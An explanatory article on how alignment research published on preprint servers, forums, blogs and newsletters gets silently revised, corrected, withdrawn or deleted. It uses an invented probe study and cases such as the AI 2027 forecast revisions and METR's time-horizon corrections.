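# Silent revisions, withdrawals and version history in research published on forums, preprint servers and blogs

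## Where alignment research is published and what happens when a text changes

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The field has conferences and a few journals, but much of its work appears first, and some of it only, in informal venues, which publish without journal peer review. These include preprint servers, forums, blogs, newsletters and organisations' own websites. Their texts are part of the research record, the published work that later work cites and builds on. In most of these venues, authors can change a text after other people have relied on it, and the venues differ widely in how much of the change readers can see.

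### The informal venues

The venue closest to academic publishing is arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), its founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, recalls writing the first software over a couple of afternoons in August 1991 so that a small group of physicists could share drafts by automated email. Volunteer moderators, who are working scientists, glance at each submission, usually at the title and abstract, to judge whether it suits the subject area, but they do not peer-review it.

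LessWrong is a discussion forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning, and a good part of it has always been about AI. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, which is for technical research and whose posts also appear automatically on LessWrong. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the site officially opened in October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and it carries work on AI risk and governance among many other subjects.

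AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish research on their own websites, as do organisations such as METR that evaluate models built by others. One company may have several such sites. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared companies by the posts on their research pages. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, so the comparison had probably undercounted them. Individual researchers also write on personal blogs and in email newsletters.

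### How much of the field appears there

Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected and analysed existing alignment research in *Researching Alignment Research*. They write that researchers share ideas across different media to exchange them faster, but that this makes the field opaque and hard for newcomers to enter.

Much alignment research may be published on one site, the Alignment Forum. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, reports that Kirchner and colleagues found a substantial portion of alignment research there, and that about half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called it their primary platform for sharing research. The survey figure is a share of respondents, not of texts.

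Formal publication has grown quickly since then. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers, a wider category than alignment, at ten conference venues and found 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Whether the informal share has fallen depends on how fast forum and blog writing grew over the same years. The current share is unknown because no count seems to cover both formal and informal work with one definition.

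Reviewers of the field treat its informal literature as too large to ignore. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed papers, but it acknowledges that this leaves out a significant portion of AI safety work and names LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a structured list of some 800 links, and its reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter to compile it.

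People outside the field also rely on unreviewed texts. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that companies, academics and others cite when they comment on proposed AI rules. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the regulator received the comment. Those citations covered 921 distinct preprints, 401 of which were later published in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the other 520 will presumably follow, because many were recent. The figures cover AI research in general, with no separate count for alignment, but they show that comments to regulators can rely on documents that their authors can still replace.

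A new journal may change some of this. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out the plan for it, describes alignment research as scattered across journals, machine learning conferences, workshops and informal outlets, with no standard venue. It says the informal outlets are fast, but only the most popular work on them gets deep expert review. *The Alignment Journal*, whose editors began inviting submissions in 2026, promises a "version of record" for each article, a definitive text that never changes. The editors also require authors to post a preprint on arXiv or a similar server, so even a paper with a fixed journal text will have a second public copy that its authors can keep revising.

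### What can happen to a post

In a hypothetical example, a researcher publishes a forum post on Monday about a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activity. The researcher reports that the probe detects lies with 94% accuracy. On Wednesday, another team cites that figure.

On Friday the researcher discovers that some of the test examples were also in the training data, and that the true accuracy is 71%. She changes 94% to 71% in the post and tells nobody. The post has now had two *versions*, a version being the text of a document as it stood between two changes. The one with 94% is a *superseded version* because a later version has replaced it. Her edit is a *silent revision*, a change to a published text with no notice to the reader. (Studies of journals call this a "stealth correction".) Anyone who follows Wednesday's citation finds 71%, with no sign that the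 post ever gave another number, and may well conclude that the citing team misread it.

She could instead have put a line at the top saying that the post first gave 94%, that an overlap between training and test data had inflated this figure, and that the right figure is 71%. That is a *correction notice*, a visible statement of what was wrong in a published text and what replaces it. She could also keep a *changelog*, a dated list of every change, at the foot of the post. Both depend on her diligence and honesty. A *version history* depends less on her, because the platform stores the earlier versions with their dates and lets readers open them.

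Two months later a colleague shows that the probe was picking up long answers and had never detected lies, so correcting the numbers would not fix the post. The researcher can *withdraw* the post by marking it as no longer offered, usually leaving the old text readable. A *retraction* is a more formal declaration, usually from a journal, that readers should not rely on a published work. A forum post normally has no editor with the standing to issue one, although a journal that had printed the same study could retract its own copy. The researcher can also *delete* the post, which removes it from its address. The citing team's link then leads to an error page, and nobody can use it to check whether the team quoted the post correctly or whether the post was wrong.

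### The arXiv version system

On arXiv, the researcher could not have overwritten the number. According to the arXiv help page *Submission Version Availability*, each public paper has one permanent identifier, and every replacement or withdrawal adds a new version under it. Versions are marked v1, v2 and so on at the end of the identifier, and each carries the date its author submitted it. Old versions stay open to everyone under "Submission history" on the paper's main page, and the author cannot remove them. A link without a version number always shows the newest version, so its text may change from one year to the next, while a link ending in v1 keeps showing the first version.

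The rule also applies to the comments line and most other descriptive fields, according to a second help page, *To replace an article*. Authors can add only a journal reference, a report number, or a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article) without creating a new version. They can fix mistakes freely before arXiv announces a paper, when the public has not yet seen it.

arXiv also asks authors to explain each replacement in the comments line, and warns that readers who find no explanation "will generally assume the worst". The help page offers "typos corrected, references added" as a model. A comment like that is useful, but the reader has to take the author's word for what counts as a typo. Anyone who needs to be sure has to open both versions and compare them.

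arXiv also asks authors to replace a paper no more than once a week, and it leaves revisions after the fifth version out of the daily email that tells subscribers about new and changed papers. This is meant to reduce noise for subscribers, but it also means the email omits a sixth version even if it overturns the paper's main result.

Versions of one arXiv paper can differ greatly. They may be short and long forms of the paper, translations, errata, or later stages with a different title or list of authors. An author who makes several attempts at a famous proof may have to post them all under one identifier, even if the second attempt keeps nothing from the first. When an author splits a long paper, one part replaces the original as a new version and the other parts get their own identifiers. A citation to the long paper that gives no version number then leads to the shorter paper, which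 may lack the cited passage.

arXiv's version system grew out of a flaw in the original design, which gave each submission a lasting identifier but let authors update the text behind it. Ginsparg names two resulting problems. New content could appear older than it was, even by accident, and correcting or removing content could leave "dangling citations", which refer to something no longer there.

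The invented study shows both problems. If the researcher had added a second finding in June to a paper dated March, that finding would have carried the March date, ahead of a rival who published it in May. That matters on arXiv because researchers accept its date stamps as proof of who was first. The team that cited 94% would have been citing a number that no longer appeared anywhere. Keeping every dated version prevents both problems. The ban on quiet changes to the comments line exists for the same reason. *To replace an article* points out that such edits would in effect carry the date of the previous version.

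Ginsparg also sees version history as useful in disputes, because if an author's claim shifts subtly between versions, readers can check what it was at each date without relying on memory. However, authors' embarrassing errors stay public permanently, and Ginsparg reports that some authors claim to "sweat bullets" before they submit. He considers this one reason serious researchers take care over the first version.

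### What a reader sees elsewhere

LessWrong also stores earlier versions of posts, but ordinarily does not show them to readers. In *How to see the last update date of a post*, a user wanted to know how current a post was. A member of the site's team replied that normal posts had no visible version history, but that programmers could retrieve it through the site's API (an interface for software) and the team would open the history of particular posts on request. Administrators can mark an edit as a "major revision", and the post's page then lists its major revisions. The team first built this feature for two books' worth of older posts, with three levels of revision, and promised in the announcement, *New versions of posts in Map and Territory*, to extend it to everyone soon. Ordinary posts still lacked it at the time of the team member's later reply, though the site may have changed since.

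According to LessWrong's FAQ, moderators can also edit posts, which they mostly do to fix formatting, and they leave a comment saying so. In extreme cases they can move a post back to its author's drafts, which removes it from public view. The EA Forum started from LessWrong's open-source code, but a different team runs it and chooses its features, so the two sites may handle edits differently.

Owners of personal sites handle revisions in their own ways. *Versioning prose* lists the common ones: a note beginning "EDIT:", a "History" section, a date of last modification, or a public record in Git, a program that logs every change to a set of files. The essay also warns that readers take a "last substantive revision" date to mean the whole page is current, when the revision may have changed only one part.

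| Venue | Old text | Date of the change | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | Every announced version, open to all | On every version | In the comments line, if the author gives one |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | On the page for major revisions only; otherwise through the API or the site's team | As for the old text | Only if the author or a moderator adds a note |
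| Personal website or blog | Only if the owner publishes a history | Only if the page gives one, and it may apply to part of the page | Only if the owner adds a note |
| Newsletter on Substack | In the emailed copy; the web page has the new text | Only if the author adds it | Only if the author adds it |
| Blog or newsletter on Ghost | In the author's editor, and in any emailed copy | In the author's editor | Only if the author adds it |
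| Website of a laboratory or evaluator | At the organisation's discretion | At the organisation's discretion | At the organisation's discretion |

Ghost, a publishing system for blogs and newsletters, keeps multiple versions of each post but doesn't publish this history for readers. Ghost's *Post history* (2023) introduced a screen where writers can browse and restore these versions to recover lost work.

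On Substack, a newsletter service, an author can publish a post to the web and email it to subscribers in one step. *How to use the Substack editor* explains that later edits change only the web copy, and that the only way to email a corrected text is to create a new post. The guide also mentions that authors who import old posts from another site can backdate them. This helps keep an archive in order, but it means that the author supplies the date on such a page, whereas arXiv's dates come from its server.

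If the invented post had gone out as a newsletter, every subscriber would still have the 94% in their inbox after the web page had changed to 71%. The emailed copies would keep the error in circulation, but they might also be the only record of the original text. Forum posts can also differ from their emailed copies. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week to email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and more than half of the subscribers typically open the message. If an author corrects one of those posts a day later, more than 15,000 people may already have seen the uncorrected text.

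### What a citation relies on

A citation to any of these texts relies on three things. The text must still exist where the citation points, and it must still contain what the citing author took from it. Content drift, a change in what a web address shows after someone has cited it, can remove or alter that content without breaking the link. Finally, if the text was wrong, people who read the citation need a way to find out.

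arXiv's stored versions take care of the existence of the text, and they preserve its wording for anyone who cites a version number. They do much less about errors. Someone who saved the first version of the probe paper, or who met the 94% in another team's article, will not hear of the second version unless they return to the paper's page or happen to read that day's mailing.

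## Revising a published text: when to add a note and when to issue a new version

arXiv's rules determine what happens to the old text when an author revises a paper, but on most forums, blogs and organisations' websites the author decides, usually alone. The right way to handle a revision depends mainly on how much it changes the text's meaning and whether anyone has already replied to or cited the passage.

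### How large the change is

In *Editing standards for this site*, a blogger divides edits into four tiers and sets a response for each. The invented study of the lie-detecting probe can illustrate each tier.

- **Typo or formatting.** The researcher fixes a misspelt word. Readers get no note.
- **Clarification.** She rewrites a confusing sentence about how the probe works, and the argument and every factual claim stay as they were. She adds one dated line to a list of updates at the foot of the post.
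- **Correction.** She changes 94% to 71%. A factual claim was wrong, so she always adds a note, and the note gives both the old claim and the new one.
- **Substantive edit.** She finds that the probe only ever detected long answers, and rewrites the conclusion. She adds a note and, before she touches the text, saves a dated copy of the old version and links to it. The same goes for a change to the framing or recommendations, or for adding or removing a section.

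Under the blogger's rules for doubtful cases, the author chooses the tier before making the edit, goes one tier up when unsure, and gives a batch of mixed edits the highest tier that applies to any of them. Without that last rule, an author could include a new conclusion among wording changes and call the whole batch a clarification. Misprinted digits belong with the corrections. An author who typed 17% for 71% will think of it as a typo, but anyone who read the first text came away with a false result.

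*Versioning prose* points out that most readers of a blog post probably arrive late and don't care whether a given sentence was in the original. Marking every change with "EDIT:" serves the few who read the post early at the expense of everyone else. Wikipedia instead stores every edit in a history, which makes it hard to find the one that changed something important. The foreword to a new edition of a book is a reasonable compromise, because the author names the main differences and leaves out the small ones.

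### Whether anyone has replied or cited

Suppose the researcher wrote that her probe "detects lies in any setting", and a commenter quoted the phrase and objected to it. She agrees that she put it badly and changes "in any setting" to "in our test set". The old wording should stay visible next to the new, struck through, with a short dated note. A line at the foot of the post would be enough for a clarification, but here the commenter would look careless if the quoted phrase no longer appeared in the post.

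Strikethrough works well for a phrase or a number, but poorly for whole paragraphs, which become tiring to read. Copying a page as plain text also often removes the strikethrough, so the abandoned claim looks current.

A dated note works for correcting a fact. It can go beside the passage if the fact is a detail, but a correction to a headline result needs to go at the top, because many readers stop after the summary. If the conclusion changes, the author can issue a new version at the same address, provided the site lets readers open the old one. Otherwise, a new post is better, linked from the top of the old one. The new post gets its own date and comments, and the old comments stay under the text they were about. The drawbacks are that the discussion is split and that search engines and existing links will keep sending people to the old post.

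| Change | Nobody has replied or cited | Someone has replied or cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typo or formatting | Edit without a note | Edit without a note |
| Clarification | Dated line at the foot | Dated note beside the passage, with the old wording struck through if a reply quotes it |
| Corrected fact | Dated note with the old and new claims | The same, at the top if the fact is a main result |
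| Changed conclusion | New version, with the old one saved and linked | New post, linked from the top of the old one |

Authors can see replies, but they often can't see citations. A paper, a private memo or a comment to a regulator can rely on a blog post without the blogger knowing. The right-hand column is safer for anything that has had readers and has been public for more than a few days.

### The case for improving a post in place

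Some writers would prefer to keep revising one post and rarely start a new one, but readers may miss the revisions. One EA Forum author posted a request for suggestions of research to evaluate, then improved it and added a bounty over the next few days. Most readers had seen only the first draft, when it was on the front page. Posting the request again would have cluttered the forum, and deleting the first post would have lost its comments and broken the links to it. The author edited the original post instead, but still added to the clutter by writing a second post to draw attention to the edit.

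The argument for editing in place is strong but incomplete. The text stays at one address, so existing links keep working and later readers get the better text. If every improvement needs a new post, readers have to work out which of several similar posts is current.

The same author also listed the objections to changing a published text. Comments on the earlier version may stop making sense, other people's posts may link to a claim that is gone, and a writer can avoid admitting a mistake by editing it out.

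Careful editing can deal with much of the first two objections. The author advised keeping the structure of the post, leaving a placeholder such as "(this section deleted)" where a heading used to be, and marking changed passages with footnotes. If the main point changes so much that old links to the post no longer fit, the writer should publish the revised text as a new post. This advice doesn't help with the third objection, because a writer who wants to hide a mistake won't follow it. Readers can then establish what the post used to claim only from a copy that the writer doesn't control.

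A forum shows a post to most of its readers only once, when it is new, so a later revision may get little attention. The author suggested giving each user a small ration of credits for returning improved posts to the front page, perhaps one post every two months. Without a ration, people would have a reason to tinker with old posts just to get them seen again. A commenter proposed marking each post as new for its first week, so that readers expect large changes, and then reposting it in more or less final form. This suits forum discussion, where most objections tend to arrive in the first few days.

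Whether to edit a page in place depends a lot on why people link to it. Readers who follow a link to an installation guide or a reading list want the latest text, but readers who follow a link to an argument or a forecast often want to know what the author claimed at the time. Some pages, including two of the best-known on AI progress, have to serve both kinds of reader.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

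*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the site within weeks. One of its research supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. It used two models. One extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the abilities it would still lack.

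Eli Lifland then changed both models. The page dates the changes to 7 May 2025, but they appeared on the website only around 8 June, and nobody announced them. Lifland's median, the date by which the forecast event is as likely as not to have happened, moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

A computational physicist had by then written most of a long critique of the April models. He noticed the new version, had to add a section on it, and published the critique later in June. He argued that most of his objections still applied, and linked to an archived copy of the method as he had first found it. Lifland replied, apologizing for "quietly updating" the forecast and promising an announcement soon. The group also paid the critic $500 for the mistakes he had found.

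The page itself had a notice, so this was not strictly a silent revision. The notice was excellent in some ways. The summary table has the April and May medians in neighbouring rows, and an appendix lists each change with its effect on the result. The biggest change was a new treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first model's median and 8 to the second's. Lifland also linked the changed code and thanked the person who had suggested or inspired the changes.

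The release was the weak part. People who had read the forecast in April had no reason to look again. The label "May 7 update" gives the impression that the new numbers were public a month before they were. The critic also found that most of the new equations had no written explanation yet. Only part of the page had been updated, and the "all-things-considered" forecast, in which the authors adjust the models' results by judgement, still dated from April. A reader in June could have taken Lifland's median to be 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030, depending on which row of the table they read.

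Both sides handled small corrections well during the argument. Lifland first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move the group's overall median much. He later added a note, marked as an edit, saying that it plausibly would. The critic had accused the forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their write-up. When he found it in a table, he added a note that included his old claim and an apology for having accused them of a falsehood.

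A chart was harder to correct because it existed in several copies. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15. Later copies had the right value, but the critic found the wrong one still on the *AI 2027* site.

In December 2025 the forecasters added more dated notes to the old page, including one that reports a bug. In the models, AI increasingly speeds up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the page's example, research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. The forecasters meant the extra speed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total speed of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially instead, which gives 3.06. The models therefore had AI helping too much too early, and the mistake shifted the median by about nine months.

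The critic had already questioned this part of the model in June. The critic ran the formula backwards in time and found that it put research in 2022 well below normal speed, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The intended formula would not have had that flaw, because it never falls below 1.

The note on the bug is exemplary in most respects. It is dated and gives the intended formula, the actual one and the size of the effect. But it appears only in the two places where the page describes the method. The summary table, which is what most people will quote, still has the old medians with no mention of the nine months. A link at the top to the authors' new model, released on 31 December, helps readers who want the current forecast, but not those who want to know how far to trust the old one.

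After the new model came out, several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date for AI to end humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles had compared the old *most likely year* with a new *median*. For a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the most likely year, so the comparison exaggerated the change. The group admitted that it had not shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A note about a revised number needs to give the same quantity before and after the revision, so that readers don't compare two different quantities.

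The same post has a dated history of the two main forecasters' views, which is more useful than any single version of the forecast page. Daniel Kokotajlo's history goes back to 2018. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, and he cites corrections to the timelines model as one reason.

Since then the group has mostly published its revisions as new posts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they intended to update regularly, and that the August post was late partly because they needed time to document changes to the model. The group uses notes for smaller revisions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress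 on measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in the scenario. A July note directly below gives a revised figure of about 75%, and the original 65% remains in the text.

The forecast is now close to where the scenario began. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly, and they open the post by warning that the modelling may contain errors and asking for corrections.

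The "2027" forecasts from April 2025 and November 2026 are for different milestones, so comparing them doesn't show that the forecast moved later and then back again. The earlier milestone was a superhuman coder, which only has to write code. The later one was a superhuman AI researcher, which a company that had one would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

### METR's time horizon

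The first AI 2027 model started from measurements by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR updates its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as it tests new models. The main figure for each AI model is its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of the measure with version 1.1, which used the same method on a larger set of tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that used the new results to argue for short AI timelines, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, then the top model, rose about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, as a reader noted in *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The model itself had not changed. The doubling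 time for time horizons since 2023 changed more, from 165 days under version 1.0 to 131 days under version 1.1.

METR announced this change well. It gave the new measure a version number, published a separate announcement, and kept the 1.0 results on the page beside the 1.1 results. Someone who cited the older figure for Opus 4.5 can therefore point to the version it came from. However, the results page has a dated list of updates going back to March 2025 that omits the release of version 1.1. Readers can also miss an announcement. The reader who compared the two figures had only just come across the release, and thought that other AI news had overshadowed it.

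The second revision corrected a mistake. Alexander Barry explains it in a note that METR published on 20 March 2026. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

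METR meant to choose the *h* and β that made the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. Until 3 March, however, its code maximised something slightly different:

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty that grows with the steepness of the curve. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. In this case there was no good reason to prefer flat curves, but the penalty produced a flatter curve with a slightly worse fit.

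A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer 50% horizon. Such a model succeeds at most of the tasks, and METR had none over 30 hours, so the short and medium tasks largely determine where the curve goes. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. A curve through that point drops to 50% at 8 hours if its slope is 1, and at about 9 hours 20 minutes if its slope is 0.9. In this made-up example, removing the penalty would raise the slope from 0.9 to 1 and cut the horizon by 14%.

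For weak models the effect was the opposite. They fail most of the tasks, so the long tasks do more to determine the curve, and flattening it moves the 50% point towards shorter times. The mistake had therefore lowered the figures for weak models and raised those for strong ones, which would have made progress look somewhat faster than it was. When METR fixed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The 80% horizons generally rose, because the mistake had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. METR left the penalty in the code but changed the 10 to 100,000, which makes it too small to matter.

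METR announced the fix promptly and candidly on its results page, where people go for the numbers. The entry for 3 March in the page's list of updates reads: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." But the entry doesn't give the size or direction of the change, and a reader could easily take it for a technicality. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions "a modelling error correction" in a list of recent work. The explanation that users of the figures needed, with the formula and a chart of every model before and after, came 17 days after the fix.

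The version number is a bigger problem. METR changed it when new tasks shifted the figure for Opus 4.5 by 11%, but not when a fix shifted the figures for some models by up to 20%. As a result, two different figures for the same model can both be labelled "Time Horizon 1.1", one from February and one from March. A label such as 1.1.1 would have distinguished them. The figure of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the fix.

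METR could answer that 20% is small next to the uncertainty in these measurements, since the true value could often be half or twice the published one. Other choices also change the figures substantially. In Barry's note, for example, leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis from November, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that counting humans' failed attempts raised the figures for individual models by 28–47%.

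But people use the published number and tend to forget the range around it. The AI 2027 forecasters, for example, entered METR's starting value into their first model as 15 minutes, with no uncertainty. METR was also right to treat the penalty differently from the choices in Barry's note. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to include public tasks, so METR described that uncertainty and left its results unchanged. The penalty was a mistake, and a mistake calls for a correction notice even when the new figure is well inside the old error bars.

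By May 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the strongest models, and METR added a warning to the results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next large revision on 20 November as a separate post with its own title, date and list of contributors, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons from November and from the previous winter were therefore measured on different sets of tasks, and anyone who compares them needs to give the date of each.

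## Withdrawing or deleting a published text

Some errors are too large for a note or a new version to fix. Once the researcher learns that her lie-detecting probe detected only long answers, her post may have no result left to correct. She can withdraw it or delete it. Most preprint servers allow only withdrawal, while forums and blogs make it easy to delete a text.

### Withdrawal on preprint servers

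An arXiv author can delete a submission freely until arXiv announces it. To withdraw it after that, according to the help page *Withdrawing an article*, the author has to fill in a form with a specific reason. arXiv then creates a new version with no PDF or source files. That version's page names whoever withdrew the paper and gives the reason in the comments field, and links without a version number lead to it. The earlier versions keep their full text, under a banner warning that the current version is a withdrawal.

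arXiv rejects some reasons. Authors can't withdraw a paper because a journal has published it, or because they have a better draft. They should add a journal reference in the first case and post a replacement in the second. Some withdrawals have nothing to do with errors. When authors merge two short papers, *Submission Version Availability* tells them to replace one with the combined text and withdraw the other, with a note that points to the longer paper. Readers therefore need the reason as well as the label.

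bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and its medical counterpart medRxiv work in a similar way but mark the old text more thoroughly. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that the paper's DOI leads to a statement of the reason, and that the server stamps a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDF of every earlier version. Since 1 August 2023 it has also added "Withdrawn:" to the start of the title, so that the warning shows up in search results and academic indexes. The watermark helps people who open the PDF without seeing the web page, although copies that readers saved before the withdrawal don't have it. arXiv's instructions mention the banner on the web page but no mark on the PDF itself.

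Authors can also restore a withdrawn bioRxiv paper by posting a version without the flaw. The DOI then leads to the new version, and the withdrawal statement stays in the version history.

On other servers, "withdrawal" can mean something close to deletion. OSF, a platform that hosts several preprint services, removes the content and leaves basic details such as the title and authors. According to its help page, *Withdrawing a Preprint*, authors can choose whether to give a reason. Research Square's *alternatives to withdrawing preprint* uses "withdrawal" when the original stays readable and "removal" for a more drastic step. It describes withdrawal as the preferred procedure of most preprint platforms.

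### Taking down a forum or blog post

Authors on the EA Forum can edit a post or move it back to their drafts but can't delete it, according to the forum post *why i will not be participating in the draft amnesty*. For readers, moving a post to drafts has much the same effect as deleting it, because the text disappears and nothing in its place explains why.

In November 2022, a much-discussed post called "Women and Effective Altruism" was removed at its author's request. Haupt (2022), in *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?*, reported that the link now led to the message "Sorry, you don't have access to this page", and that some people took this as evidence of censorship. The author explained in the thread that the replies had felt mob-like, that she had no time to answer them, and that she felt increasingly unsafe because she had posted under her own name. About a day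 after a moderator passed on the complaint, the forum's developers reworded the error message to add that the usual cause was the user deleting the post.

The comments, which other people had written, also disappeared from the page. Each remained on its writer's profile, but without the surrounding conversation. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, still showed the discussion without the post, but one user pointed out that few people know the mirror exists. Another commenter argued that an author shouldn't normally be able to erase everyone else's discussion, and that the forum could have blanked the post and left the comments up. A defender of the arrangement thought it was a reasonable compromise, because determined readers could still find the comments, while a more prominent copy would draw attention to a text its author wanted gone.

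The author had republished the text on her own website with a note that the forum had heavily downvoted it. The Internet Archive had also saved a copy of the forum page, which showed a net score of +64 from more than 200 votes. The post had probably received many downvotes, but readers who saw only the note would have assumed that its score was negative.

An author who moves an Alignment Forum post to drafts probably removes the LessWrong copy too. The owner of a personal blog can delete a page without leaving even an error message that mentions the author.

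| Venue | Old text | Reason | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | Stays open under earlier versions | Required, in the comments field | None on the site |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Stays open, with a watermark | Required, in a statement at the DOI | Not covered by the withdrawal rules |
| OSF | Removed, with basic details left | Optional | Not covered by the withdrawal rules |
| EA Forum, post moved to drafts | Hidden from readers | None unless someone posts it elsewhere | Detached, but still on commenters' profiles |
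| Personal blog | At the owner's discretion | At the owner's discretion | At the owner's discretion |

Forum authors can get most of the benefits of a formal withdrawal by editing their posts. The researcher could add "Withdrawn:" to her title and open the post with a dated sentence saying that the probe responds to the length of an answer and that none of the results show that it detects lies. She could leave the rest of the post and the comments unchanged.

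### Why authors withdraw papers

The largest collection of withdrawals is WithdrarXiv, which Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built with arXiv's help. It covers more than 14,000 papers that authors or administrators had withdrawn by 19 September 2024, about one in 180 of arXiv's papers. The researchers grouped the withdrawal comments by similarity, read through the groups and defined ten categories of reasons. They then had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, assign each comment to a category.

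Critical errors, such as broken proofs, faulty experiments and miscalculations, were the most common reason for withdrawal, with 6,018 cases, or about 40%. Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. Plagiarism (136 cases) and breaches of arXiv policy (134) were rare. The remaining categories were typos, lack of novelty, administrative or legal problems, personal reasons and no stated reason.

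The researchers tested GPT-4 on this task with 1,620 comments they had labelled by hand. It scored 0.96 out of 1 overall on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and above 0.99 for critical errors. Its scores were much lower for policy breaches (0.70) and lack of novelty (0.75), so the counts for those two categories are less reliable.

However, the categories depend on what authors chose to write. Rao and colleagues' examples of papers absorbed into another publication include one with the comment that "Most of the (correct) portion of this paper has been incorporated" into the other paper. Presumably the rest was wrong, so the number of withdrawals that involved an error may be higher than 6,018. But the 6,018 also counts some papers more than once. About 11% of the identifiers in the collection are repeat versions, because arXiv records each withdrawal separately. For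 one paper, versions 3 and 5 are both withdrawals, which suggests that the author restored it in between.

Withdrawal rates differ greatly by field. Authors had withdrawn 8.0% of papers in differential geometry and 4.7% in combinatorics, but only 1.3% in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision. A gap in the main proof can leave a mathematician with nothing to publish, whereas a machine learning researcher who finds a bug can often rerun the experiment and post a new version with different numbers. The lower rate in machine learning therefore doesn't show that its papers contain fewer errors. Much alignment research can also be corrected by rerunning experiments, so counting withdrawals would probably miss most of its corrections.

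### How little the notices say

A notice that names the error lets readers work out whether it affects them. If the researcher explains that her probe responds to length, a team that used her test questions but not her probe knows that its work may be fine. The team couldn't work this out from a notice that read only "Withdrawn due to an error."

Most notices on arXiv seem closer to the vague kind. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check whether the comment in each of the 6,018 critical-error cases clearly specified the error. Of these, 2,190 (36%) passed, and the researchers kept 1,225 of those after checking them by hand.

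The 36% is approximate. The researchers wanted to build a test for AI error-checkers, so besides the model's mistakes they discarded some specific comments, such as those that blamed a code bug nobody could find by reading the paper. They also discarded repeat versions and comments in other languages. The share of informative notices is therefore probably between 20% and 36%, provided that the model didn't wrongly reject many. The researchers manually reviewed only the comments it had accepted, so the number of wrong rejections is unknown.

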